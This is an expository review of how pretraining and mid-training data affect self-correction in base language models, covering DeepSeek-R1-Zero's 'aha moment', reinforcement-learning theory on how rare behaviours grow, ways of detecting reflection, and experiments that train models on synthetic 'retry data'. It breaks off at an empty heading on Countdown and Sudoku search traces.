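# How pretraining data shapes self-correction in base language models

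## Self-correction in language models and the stages of training

Self-correction is when a language model stops partway through an answer, marks something it has already written as wrong, and replaces it with something better. Some models do this constantly on mathematics problems, often after the word "wait", while others of similar size almost never do. Researchers disagree about where the behavior comes from. A model may learn it from examples of people or other models correcting themselves in the text from which it learned to write. Or it may come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and earns a reward for correct answers. If the behavior depends on the text, developers who choose the wrong text at the start may be unable to make up for it with later training.

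Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and number puzzles, and from models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest commercial systems are much bigger, and people use them for many other tasks.

### The stages of training

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. Training on text adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. This objective has no separate term for truth, so the model learns to do whatever writers in the training text usually do after a slip in their algebra, whether that is carrying on or stopping to correct it.

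Developers begin with pretraining, a long stage of next-token prediction over a very large body of text. Many then add mid-training, a shorter stage that keeps the same objective but uses selected data, often rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Mid-training can change a model a great deal. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tested saved copies of OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers released every stage, on the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. The model solved 0.1% of them after pretraining and 35.7% after mid-training. Some of that gain may come from the model learning to give answers in the expected form.

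These stages produce a base model, which continues text and has not yet been tuned to follow instructions. Base models can differ considerably in their training data. One may be trained only on web pages and books, while another is trained on a large amount of worked reasoning during mid-training. Researchers can also give a finished base model more next-token training on text they choose, which is called continued pretraining. This lets them change the data while keeping everything else the same.

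The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts, written by people or by another model. Developers often use reasoning traces, the long written-out thinking of a reasoning model, and a model that imitates these tends to pick up that model's phrasing as well as its methods.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solution to a problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and the reward is typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model is given no example solutions, and the reward doesn't depend on how it reached the answer. Each complete response the model samples in this stage is called a rollout. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning, is called zero-RL.

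The two common algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Both raise the probability of tokens in rollouts that did better than expected, lower it in rollouts that did worse, and cap how far one update can move a token's probability. They differ in how they set the expected reward. PPO uses a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that training this network takes a lot of compute. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of rollouts for the same problem, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and scales the difference by how much the group's rewards vary. If 4 of 16 rollouts reach the right answer, every token in those 4 gets the same upward push, whether or not it helped, so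 a "wait" is reinforced as much as a multiplication. If all 16 fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Four kinds of reflective behaviour

Writers on this subject use "reflection", "verification", "backtracking" and "self-correction" loosely and sometimes interchangeably. A worked example helps to keep them apart. Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Take the numbers 2, 5, 9 and 25, with the rule that the player must use each exactly once, and the target 64. A model might write:

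> 9 × 5 = 40, and adding 25 gives 65. Wait, 9 × 5 is 45, so the sum is 70. Only the 2 is left. Is this a sensible way to use the 25? 70 − 2 = 68, 70 + 2 = 72 and 70 ÷ 2 = 35, so no. Go back to the start and try 25 × 2 = 50. Then 50 + 9 = 59, and 59 + 5 = 64. Check: 25 × 2 + 9 + 5 = 50 + 14 = 64, and each number appears once.

Reflection, the broadest term, covers any text in which the model examines its earlier reasoning, whether or not the answer improves. It includes the question about the 25 and everything the narrower terms cover. Self-correction is reflection that replaces one of the model's own wrong steps or answers with a right one, which happens once here, when 45 replaces 40. "Wait" is the revision marker, the word or phrase that opens the reconsideration. Backtracking is explicitly giving up a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point, as when the model goes back to the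 start. Verification is checking a result against the problem or by a second calculation, as in the last sentence of the example.

A model can backtrack without correcting itself, although *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) treats backtracking as inherently tied to self-correction because both let a model revisit earlier decisions. When the model in the example goes back to the start, its arithmetic is correct by then, and it starts over only because its approach has led nowhere. A model also isn't correcting itself when it verifies a right answer at length or changes a right step into a wrong one.

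### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

The question became prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The report included DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek produced by applying zero-RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a reasoning process followed by an answer, each inside its own tags. DeepSeek deliberately did not ask the model to reflect or to use a particular strategy, in order to see what the training would produce. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the model used the tags. According to the current version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each question, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

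Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the first version of the report. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek wrote that reflection and the search for alternative approaches "arise spontaneously" as the model interacts with its training environment. It highlighted an intermediate version's attempt to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

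The passage shows reflection and backtracking by the definitions above. It is less clear whether it shows self-correction, because DeepSeek printed it with cuts, the algebra visible before the interruption is correct, and the excerpt ends with the model about to square both sides again.

Guo, Yang and colleagues published the work in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with the AIME figure now at 77.9%. They tied the "aha moment" to a sudden increase in the word "wait" and added counts of reflective words. According to the supplement, three human experts agreed on ten such words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to seven-fold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000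 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

These figures show that the model's text changed during reinforcement learning, but they are weaker evidence that reflection began there. "But", "however" and "check" are ordinary words in mathematical explanations, and longer answers contain more of every word. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on the same 500 mathematics problems and found that the average correct response grew from 621 to 4,965 characters, an eight-fold increase. The word counts and response lengths come from different problems, so the comparison is rough, but an increase in length that large would be enough to explain a five- to seven-fold rise in raw word counts, even if the wording stayed the same.

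The algorithm may cause some of the lengthening. GRPO divides each rollout's update by the rollout's length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. Liu and colleagues argue that this pushes a model towards longer wrong answers whether or not its reasoning improves.

At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped at that point. The late spikes in "wait" occurred close to this change, so the model may simply have had more room for a behavior it had already begun to develop.

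The count of reflective words rose five- to seven-fold, so it did not start from zero. Liu and colleagues also found reflective passages in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning.

### Imitation and discovery

According to the imitation account, a model learns to correct itself from training text in which people or other models do so, and reinforcement learning can only change how often it does this. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) favors this account. It describes how models fail to fix errors in their own output that they would fix in someone else's, and attributes this "blind spot" to the composition of the training data. Fine-tuning on text with errors and corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. This is good evidence that such text can instill the habit, but it doesn't show whether anything else can.

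On the discovery account, any training that rewards right answers will eventually produce self-correction, because a solution that includes a check has a second chance to end correctly. Such solutions earn more reward on average, so the algorithm makes them more common. *SRPO* (2025), a report on large-scale reinforcement learning, describes reflection this way, as an "adaptive behavior" of a model under optimization. Its researchers saw little checking early in training and a gradual increase afterwards.

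The imitation and discovery accounts agree about much of what researchers observe. If a base model already corrects itself once in a thousand solutions, both allow that reinforcement learning can make this common. They differ over a base model whose training text contained no self-correction at all. If models learn self-correction only by imitation, reinforcement learning should still raise such a model's accuracy, through fewer slips or a better choice of method, but self-correction should stay absent until someone adds examples of it. If models can discover self-correction through reinforcement learning, it should appear anyway, perhaps late, provided that the problems are hard enough for checking to improve results. The pretraining text would then affect how quickly a model learns to correct itself more than whether it does. No available base model is guaranteed to have been trained on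 text free of corrections, so researchers approximate one, either by training small models from scratch on text they control or by comparing released model families that differ in how much they reflect, above all Qwen and Llama.

Guo and colleagues do not fully take either side. They write that reflection "seemed to emerge organically" during reinforcement learning. Yet in the supplement they note that the pretraining text of DeepSeek-V3-Base contained a lot of mathematics and code, and they infer that the model had been trained on a significant volume of reasoning traces. They think this enabled it to generate plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

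Guo and colleagues also ran a control with Qwen2-Math-7B. It was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so it could not have been trained on the output of such models. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies on its own. But they report only accuracy for this run, not how often the model produced reflective passages before and after training, so the result doesn't show whether it discovered new strategies or just got better at mathematics. Its earlier training data may also have included examples of people correcting themselves.

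### Why published text may hold few corrected mistakes

It is uncertain how often people correct their own errors in published text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, conjecture that it is rare because an author who notices an error while writing deletes it, so the published article contains only the finished argument. A model could therefore be trained on a million correct proofs that never show a mathematician noticing a mistake. Ye and colleagues do not test this conjecture by counting corrections in any body of text.

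Collections of solutions provide similar evidence. In their supplement, Guo and colleagues cite the lack of explicit reflection and verification in human answers as a reason to skip supervised fine-tuning. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes an attempt to add reasoning behaviours to human-written solutions. One of the editing prompts was left out because the human data contained no incorrect solutions to work on.

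Self-correction is rare in pretraining text, but it does occur. Forum threads, lecture transcripts and chat logs preserve slips that an editor would have removed, and DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Text written by other models is another source. DeepSeek deliberately added no synthetic data, but its researchers noticed that some of the web pages they had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data ended in July 2024, so those answers must predate the public release of o1. Base models with later data may have been unintentionally trained on reasoning traces from the open web, which makes them harder to use as a test of the discovery account.

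### How researchers detect reflection

The easiest method is to count words that usually signal reconsideration, but its accuracy depends heavily on which words are chosen. Liu and colleagues used only 15 terms, such as "recheck" and "think again", and excluded "wait" because in their experience it produced too many false matches. Even so, their list flagged a solution that included an instruction to increase a number "and check again", which describes a loop rather than reconsideration. A broader list can still be accurate. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) used a pattern that included "wait", "mistake" and "error", and 94 of the 100 matches that the researchers checked by hand were real reconsideration.

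Word lists also miss some self-corrections. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 often signals a change of mind with "alternatively", which isn't on DeepSeek's own list of ten words. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero in which the model corrected itself without any "wait, wait" phrasing.

A second method is to ask another language model to judge whether each solution contains reflection. The judge can recognise a change of approach even when no keyword marks it, but its verdicts depend on its instructions and are sometimes wrong. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), for instance, instructs its judge to expect backtracking in only 10% of solutions. Liu and colleagues used both the word list and the judge so that each could filter out the other's false positives.

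Kou and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 60 sentences that OLMo-3 wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% by the experts' labels. One judge tracked this rise fairly well. The other's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, which on its own would have suggested that reinforcement learning made the model revise less.

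The third method is to plant an error and see whether the model catches it. Kou and colleagues take the correct opening steps of a solution, make a copy with one arithmetic mistake, and have the model continue both, recording how often a revision marker appears within two sentences. The clean copy is essential because, without it, a model that writes "wait" everywhere would seem to catch every error. This method comes closest to measuring self-correction itself, but the experimenter introduces the mistake, and a model that flags a planted arithmetic error may still miss errors in its own reasoning.

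## What the theory of reinforcement learning predicts for rare behaviour

The imitation and discovery accounts differ on base models that rarely or never correct themselves. Simple mathematical models of reinforcement learning can narrow this difference because they predict how long a rare behaviour takes to become common. They also predict that if reflection does more harm than good, training will make it rarer.

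### Why rare behaviours grow slowly

Reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own rollouts, so it cannot reinforce self-correction if none of them contains any. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models in 2025 and concluded that reinforcement learning amplifies only behaviours that appear in successful rollouts. When Liu and colleagues drew eight answers per question from each of several base models, every model got some answers right, so reinforcement learning had something to reward. But if a model gets its right answers without correcting itself, training reinforces the other behaviours in those answers.

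To see how rarity affects speed, suppose that a single parameter, θ, sets the probability p that a behaviour appears in a rollout. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), turns θ into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the chance of a right answer is higher by D when the behaviour appears, so that the average reward is a constant plus pD. Policy gradient, the basic method on which PPO and GRPO build, changes θ in proportion to the slope of the average reward. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the slope of the average reward is

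> p(1 − p)D

This gives the speed of θ. The speed of p is that number times p(1 − p) again, because p responds to θ with that slope. If η is the learning rate,

> growth rate of p = η D p² (1 − p)²

A low probability p slows the growth of a rare behaviour in two ways. Few rollouts contain the behaviour, so training changes the parameter θ only slightly, and near the bottom of the sigmoid curve a given change in θ barely changes p.

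Under plain policy gradient, when p is small, a behaviour takes a time of roughly 1/(ηDp) to become common, so one that is 1,000 times rarer takes about 1,000 times longer. If we measure time in units of 1/(ηD), a behaviour that starts at one rollout in a thousand takes about 1,013 units to reach half of all rollouts, and one that starts at one in a million takes about 1,000,027.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same p²(1 − p)² for a simplified GRPO with an unreliable grader, and notes that a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. With a perfect grader the exponent drops from 2 to 3/2, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which is small when nearly every rollout fails. A behaviour that is 1,000 times rarer then takes only about 32 times as long to learn. Dividing by the spread helps the model learn a rare way of solving a problem it otherwise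 always fails, but it helps much less with self-correction on problems the model sometimes solves anyway, because the rewards there vary whether or not it corrects itself.

How much rarity slows learning also depends on the update rule. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) contrasts plain gradient ascent with natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. Under the natural gradient, p grows in proportion to p(1 − p)D, and a behaviour that starts at one in a million takes only twice as long to learn as one that starts at one in a thousand. Practical optimizers rescale updates differently, so the 1,000-fold figure is best read as specific to plain gradient ascent.

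No update rule solves the sampling problem, though. In a training run of 250,000 rollouts, for example, a behaviour with p = 0.001 should appear about 250 times. One with p = 0.000001 should appear 0.25 times on average, and has about a 22% chance of appearing at all. Even if it does appear once, that may not help. If the behaviour raises the success rate from 40% to 50%, the first rollout to contain it is as likely to be wrong as right, and a wrong answer would usually make the behaviour even rarer.

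Rare behaviours also have to compete with common ones that are nearly as good. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with three options whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities are 5%, 1% and 94%, policy gradient gets close to the best option within 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it moves towards the second-best option first and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it, even without sampling noise. Rad and colleagues find that when several kinds of solution are equally correct, GRPO converges on the one that was most probable at the start. A model can raise its score by fixing its mistakes or by making fewer of them, and this result suggests that it may settle on whichever it already does more often.

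### When reflection pays

The growth formula applies to self-correction only if D is positive, and it may not be. Reflection helps when the model has made an error, notices it and repairs it. It hurts when the work was correct, the model raises a false alarm and the change does damage. So

> net gain = (error rate × detection rate × repair rate) − (share of correct work × false-alarm rate × damage rate)

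The figures below are hypothetical. In every row, the model detects half of its errors and repairs 60% of those it detects, and a false alarm spoils correct work 20% of the time.

| Error rate | False-alarm rate | Gain from repairs | Loss from false alarms | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.030 | 0.036 | −0.006 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.030 | 0.009 | +0.021 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.090 | 0.028 | +0.062 |
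| 2% | 5% | 0.006 | 0.010 | −0.004 |

In the first row, training would suppress reflection even though the model catches half of its errors. Fewer false alarms or harder problems turn the loss into a gain. The last row shows that reflection can stop helping once a model makes few errors. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) describes a similar reversal. Its agent moves along a line of ten positions towards a goal, and can also take a "thought action", which leaves it in place but switches it to a better way of choosing moves. The agent first learned to think before moving, but after ten rounds of improvement it went straight to the goal without thinking. Each extra step in this setup reduces the eventual reward, which is not usually true of mathematics training.

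Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove more generally that a reasoning step becomes more probable if the model succeeds more often with it than without it, and less probable if it succeeds less often. With two options, their formula is again p(1 − p)D, but divided by the overall success rate because they train only on successful rollouts.

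The value of a step therefore depends on what the model tends to do next. In one of their examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the model writes two digits. The grader always accepts 1, 1, but accepts 2, 2 only when the prompt is 1. If the model starts out choosing 1 more than a third of the time, training raises its success rate to 100%. If it starts below a third, it follows a first 1 with a second too rarely for the first to be worthwhile, and its success rate settles at 50%. Similarly, a model that writes "Wait" but repairs its mistakes badly could learn to stop writing it before it learns to repair them. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a longer chain of decisions in which the parameter for the best action falls for a long initial period.

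There is some evidence that reflection goes badly in weak models. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) trained OLMo2-1B by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and searched its rollouts for phrases that were associated with failure. Late in training, rollouts containing "Let's recheck" were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 44% for rollouts without any of the five-word failure phrases that Wang and Chen tracked.

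This comparison does not measure D, because the model may write "Let's recheck" mainly when its reasoning has already gone wrong. Wang and Chen make the same point, and they found that rollouts reached such phrases at a steady rate throughout training. If the phrases caused the failures, training should have made them rarer. Wang and Chen also tried further pretraining on 35 million tokens of text that contained the failure phrases, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The number of rollouts with "Let's recheck" rose from 591 to 2,166, but only 6.3% of them were right. The model had already seen the search phrases in tens of thousands of documents in its original training text, but it lacked the ability to find and fix the error after writing them.

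### Self-correction as a combination of common parts

The growth formula assumes that self-correction is one indivisible behaviour with a single probability, which is a weak premise. A model may instead assemble self-correction from things it already does, such as substituting an answer back into the problem, writing "but" or trying another case. Training could make each of these more common on problems where it is useful by itself, before the model ever combines them.

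Self-correction could become much more common if training strengthens its parts separately. Suppose it needs three independent parts, each with a 1% chance of appearing at the right moment. The chance of all three appearing together is then one in a million. If training raises each part to 10%, that chance rises to one in a thousand, even if the model never samples all three together during training. By the growth formula, a part takes about 95 units of time to go from 1% to 10%, whereas the full behaviour would need about a million units to become common from its original level. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each part alone improves reward as much as the full behaviour does. Checking an answer by substituting it back might do so, but writing the word "but" probably would not.

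Training can also change the probability of responses that the model has not sampled, because every response depends on the same parameters. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes this effect in its equations for GRPO and two related algorithms, where the growth of any response depends on the rewards of other sampled responses, including responses to other questions, weighted by how strongly the responses affect one another. A self-correction that the model has never written could therefore become more likely through training on ordinary checks. The softmax function that produces the model's probabilities never gives exactly zero, so there is always some probability to increase. But the influence can also be negative, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that, under mild conditions, these algorithms concentrate probability on fewer strategies over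 time, which would work against a rare strategy.

Hanna and Corrado tested whether an agent could combine known skills in a five-by-five grid. They pretrained a small transformer to imitate an agent that output "A" before heading for the lower right corner and "B" before heading for the upper left, although the letters had no effect on the grid. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on a new task, "C", which meant visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. The pretrained agent learned to output "A", go to the first corner, output "B" and go to the second. It learned much faster than a pretrained agent that could not output the letters, and agents without pretraining never learned the task.

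This result shows that reinforcement learning can apply old skills to an unfamiliar task. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can create a combination the agent has never sampled. The agent in the pretraining data wandered back and forth between the two corners, so the pretrained model would often have produced the rewarded sequence by chance.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can efficiently assemble a chain of known steps if each correct step raises the chance of success even when some of the others are wrong. The number of updates needed then grows with the square of the chain's length. If a step helps only when all the others are right, the number of updates can grow exponentially. Self-correction seems to have some of both properties. Noticing an error helps little without a repair, but a model that substitutes its answer back into the problem and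 finds a mismatch may gain just from starting again. In a Mistral model, reflection rose from near zero during reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the model assembling it from known steps but doesn't show that it did.

### How the base model limits exploration

A separate line of theory concerns how much a learner must search, given what its base model already produces. The central quantity is coverage, the extent to which the base model gives reasonable probability to good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best attainable model to its probability under the base model. A higher coefficient means worse coverage. If the best model would give a solution a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives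 it one in a million, the coefficient is at least 500,000.

They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm must either get grades for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient. The number of features in the model and the penalty for moving away from the base model cap this requirement. Clever exploration can reduce the number of graded responses but can't avoid the sampling. In the proof, the only good response is hidden and the base model rarely produces it, so the learner must either search the parameter space by brute force or keep sampling until that response appears.

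The theorem assumes that training can only reweight the base model's probabilities through a fixed set of features, that the learner can access the model only by sampling from it, and that the objective penalizes distance from the base model. Real training also changes the features, which is one reason the bound might not hold for a new combination of skills.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion for policy gradient itself. If the base model gives the right response with probability α, the number of graded responses needed for training grows with 1/α, as in the one-parameter calculation. The number can grow exponentially with response length on problems where the base model does no better than random guessing. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on MATH-500. The post-trained model was more likely to answer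 correctly overall, but both models had an estimated probability of zero of answering the hardest questions correctly.

Their proofs assume exactly one correct response per problem, which makes the search harder than it is in mathematics, where many solutions end in the same answer. The barrier also shrinks when a grader checks every token and not just the final answer. For a 20-token response with 10 possible tokens at each position, the worst case falls from the order of 10²⁰ graded responses to the order of 200. Foster and colleagues find a similar benefit from exploring one step at a time. Self-correction may be well suited to such exploration, because its only improbable part could be the token "wait", with a likely repair after it. Ordinary zero-RL, however, grades only the finished answer and has no way to go back and try "wait" at the right place.

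All of these results concern right answers. A base model can have good coverage of right answers and still almost never correct itself, so the discovery account holds only if there are also enough problems that the model solves more often by correcting itself than by any easier route.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a grader keeps the best. For GRPO, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. They see little hope that next-token prediction will provide coverage unless the training text already contains good responses. In a simple example they give, an event happens once in a thousand cases and the training data holds a thousand cases or fewer. The data may well contain no instance of the event, and the model that fits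 the data best then gives it a probability of zero.

In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that a model's coverage sometimes got worse even as its overall fit to its training distribution kept improving. A developer who watched only the prediction loss might therefore miss a lack of self-correction. Corrected mistakes make up so little of most text that a model can predict nearly all of it well without learning to correct mistakes.

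## Models trained from scratch on text that contains corrected mistakes

If ordinary text contains few corrected mistakes, researchers can create text with a known number of them, train a model only on that text, and measure the effect. Ye and colleagues did this in August 2024, five months before DeepSeek released R1-Zero. They use the term "retry data" for text in which a correction immediately follows an error.

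There were two reasons to doubt that retry data would help. Next-token prediction teaches a model the wrong steps along with the right ones, so the model might make more mistakes. And if the aim is a solution without errors, text in which every step is right seems better to imitate.

### A dataset with labelled mistakes

The problems come from iGSM, a synthetic dataset of grade-school-style word problems. A program writes each problem and its solution from a graph of quantities, some of which depend on others. The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo 23 (after 22 the count starts again at 0), and no problem requires everyday knowledge, so the task is to find an order in which to compute the quantities. The number of operations in the solution measures difficulty. On the medium set, models train on problems with up to 15 operations and are tested on problems with up to 23. On the hard set,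 the limits are 21 and 32.

The most common error on these problems is to start defining a quantity before computing the values it depends on. The model cannot delete the words "Define" and the quantity's name once it has written them, so it continues with a made-up definition. Retry data imitates this error. At the start of each sentence of a solution, the program may insert the name of a quantity that is not yet computable, followed by a special token, [BACK]. The probability of an insertion is called the retry rate. After each insertion the program draws again with the same probability, so several false starts can occur in a row. A retry rate of 0.2 gives about one false start for every four sentences, and a rate of 0.5 gives about one per sentence.

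One of the paper's examples asks how many backpacks there are at a school called Central High. Shortened and reworded, its solution at a retry rate of 0.5 begins:

> School daypacks in each dance studio: p = 17. School daypacks in each film studio: [BACK]. Messenger backpacks in each film studio: W = 13. Classrooms at Central High: [BACK]. Backpacks at Central High: [BACK]. Film studios at Central High: B = p + W = 17 + 13 = 7.

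The sum is 7 because 30 is 7 more than 23. The first false start fails because the number of school daypacks in a film studio depends on two quantities that the solution calculates only later. Every false start stops before a wrong number appears, so the model never has to undo a calculation.

### Accuracy at equal token counts

Ye and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters. All models for a given problem set trained on the same number of tokens, about 39 billion for the medium set. False starts use up tokens, so models trained on data with a higher retry rate got through fewer problems. An answer counted as correct only if every step was also correct. Each accuracy figure comes from 4,096 problems and is the best result across two training runs and two ways of generating text.

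| Retry rate | Average over all tests (%) | Average with errors masked (%) | Medium problems with 23 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean text) | 91.8 | – | 78.3 |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 78.8 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 81.7 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 88.3 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 94.5 |

The last column covers the version that puts the question before the problem description, without masking. At a retry rate of 0.5, the failure rate on these problems falls from 21.7% to 5.5%, even though the model has seen fewer problems. The model trained on clean text already got at least 99% right on problems no longer than those in training, so nearly all of the gain is on longer ones. This fits the earlier calculation that reflection helps most where a model makes the most errors.

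Some of the gain may come from the model choosing better the first time, rather than from corrections it makes during the test. Each false start in the training text is a labelled example of a quantity that is not ready to be computed, and clean solutions contain no such examples. Blocking the [BACK] token during a test would show how much each effect contributes.

### Why the models seldom make mistakes on purpose

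Masking leaves the wrong words in the text but drops them from the training objective, so errors serve as context but the model isn't trained to produce them. Masking changed the average by no more than 0.2 percentage points in either direction.

The models also made far fewer false starts than their training text contained. At a retry rate of 0.2, a twelve-sentence training solution would contain about three false starts, but a model trained at that rate made fewer than 0.3 per problem, even on the long problems. A model trained at a rate of 0.5 made between two and four per problem, and masking reduced that number. The models' correct solutions contained hardly any more unnecessary calculations than those of the model trained on clean text.

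The explanation is that the program favours the most probable next token. Suppose that two quantities are ready to compute, eight are not, and the retry rate is 0.5. The two right choices share half of the probability, at 25% each, and the eight wrong ones share the other half, at about 6% each, so the program almost always picks a right one. After a false start, [BACK] is by far the most probable next token, because the model has learned to retry when it needs to.

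This protection may be weaker in reinforcement learning, where developers usually sample more randomly to get varied rollouts. A model that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities should produce false starts about as often as they appear in its training text, so masking might matter more than it did in these tests.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

A model trained only on clean solutions still carries some information about its mistakes. Ye and colleagues froze such a model and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, to predict whether a quantity the model had just named was ready to compute. The probe was right for 99% of all quantities but detected only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. It raised few false alarms, whereas a coin toss would flag half of the correct steps along with half of the mistakes.

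To explain why a model's internal state registers an error that the model has just made, Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has to evaluate all the candidates at once before it writes a quantity's name. Afterward, it attends to the inputs for that one quantity, so a missing input is easier to detect.

They then used the probe to steer the model. Whenever the probe flagged a sentence, the program went back to the end of the previous sentence and the model tried again, up to ten times per solution. On medium problems with 23 operations, in the version with the description first, accuracy rose from about 78% to 80%. Pretraining on retry data raised it to about 95%. Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and continues the most likely ones, brought no noticeable improvement, even when it kept as many as 32.

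In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the probe used to detect errors missed about 40% of the ones that mattered. When they replaced it with a perfect detector and kept the same random rewriting, accuracy rose substantially. So a model trained on clean text can often repair a mistake if a reliable detector locates it, and much of what retry data adds may be better detection. This complicates their conclusion that detection requires almost no extra training and that correction is a separate skill.

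### Adding corrections after pretraining

Most developers start from a finished base model, so it matters whether they can add self-correction after pretraining. Ye and colleagues first tried LoRA, a popular, lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices to add to some of them. They fine-tuned models pretrained on clean text, using retry data at a rate of 0.2 and at least half as many tokens as in pretraining. They tested seven matrix sizes, each with and without masking. With the smallest matrices, average accuracy dropped from 91.8% to 85.2%. The best of the 14 configurations reached 92.9%, compared with 96.2% for pretraining on retry data from the start. Masking raised accuracy at every size, though it had made almost no difference in pretraining.

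Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, brought the average to 96.9%. It used as many tokens as the original pretraining, so it was in effect continued pretraining. It did no better than training on retry data from the start with the same total number of tokens.

A model can therefore learn to correct itself after pretraining, but only with a lot of additional training. Ye and colleagues go further and advise against using fine-tuning to teach correction. The LoRA results only weakly support this general advice, because those runs changed only the embedding layer and two of the matrices in each attention layer, and the weights that matter for correction may lie elsewhere. The experiment also doesn't show how little retry data full fine-tuning would need. Other researchers have approached this question by varying the number of backtracks in fine-tuning examples.

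### Fake mistakes

Outside a synthetic dataset, developers have no program that can insert a step known to be wrong and a correction known to be right. Ye and colleagues therefore tried a simpler method that needs only correct solutions. At random points, a program copies the name of a quantity from later in the solution and puts [BACK] after it, which doesn't require understanding the problem. Some of the copied names aren't mistakes, because the model could already have computed the quantity at that point.

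At a rate of 0.1, the recipe worked as well as real errors, with an average of 95.5%. At 0.5, the average fell to 74.6%, far below that of clean text, while real errors at the same rate gave 97.5%. A likely cause is that text with more fake mistakes marks valid steps as wrong more often, and the models trained on it did retry more often in the tests. Masking didn't prevent the drop. A variant that copied any quantity from the problem that had not yet appeared in the solution peaked at 93.5%.

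More corrections therefore help only if the corrections are right, and in ordinary text people sometimes "correct" things that were already right. Ordinary mistakes differ from those in iGSM in other ways too. A writer may notice an algebra mistake only several lines later, after other results depend on it. The mistake is unlabeled, and the writer may replace it with another. The iGSM models learned to withdraw a bad opening as soon as they had written it, which is a narrow form of self-correction. Models trained on ordinary text may also have an advantage over a model trained on clean solutions, if stray corrections in their pretraining text have given them a latent ability to correct themselves.

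### Search traces for Countdown and Sudoku

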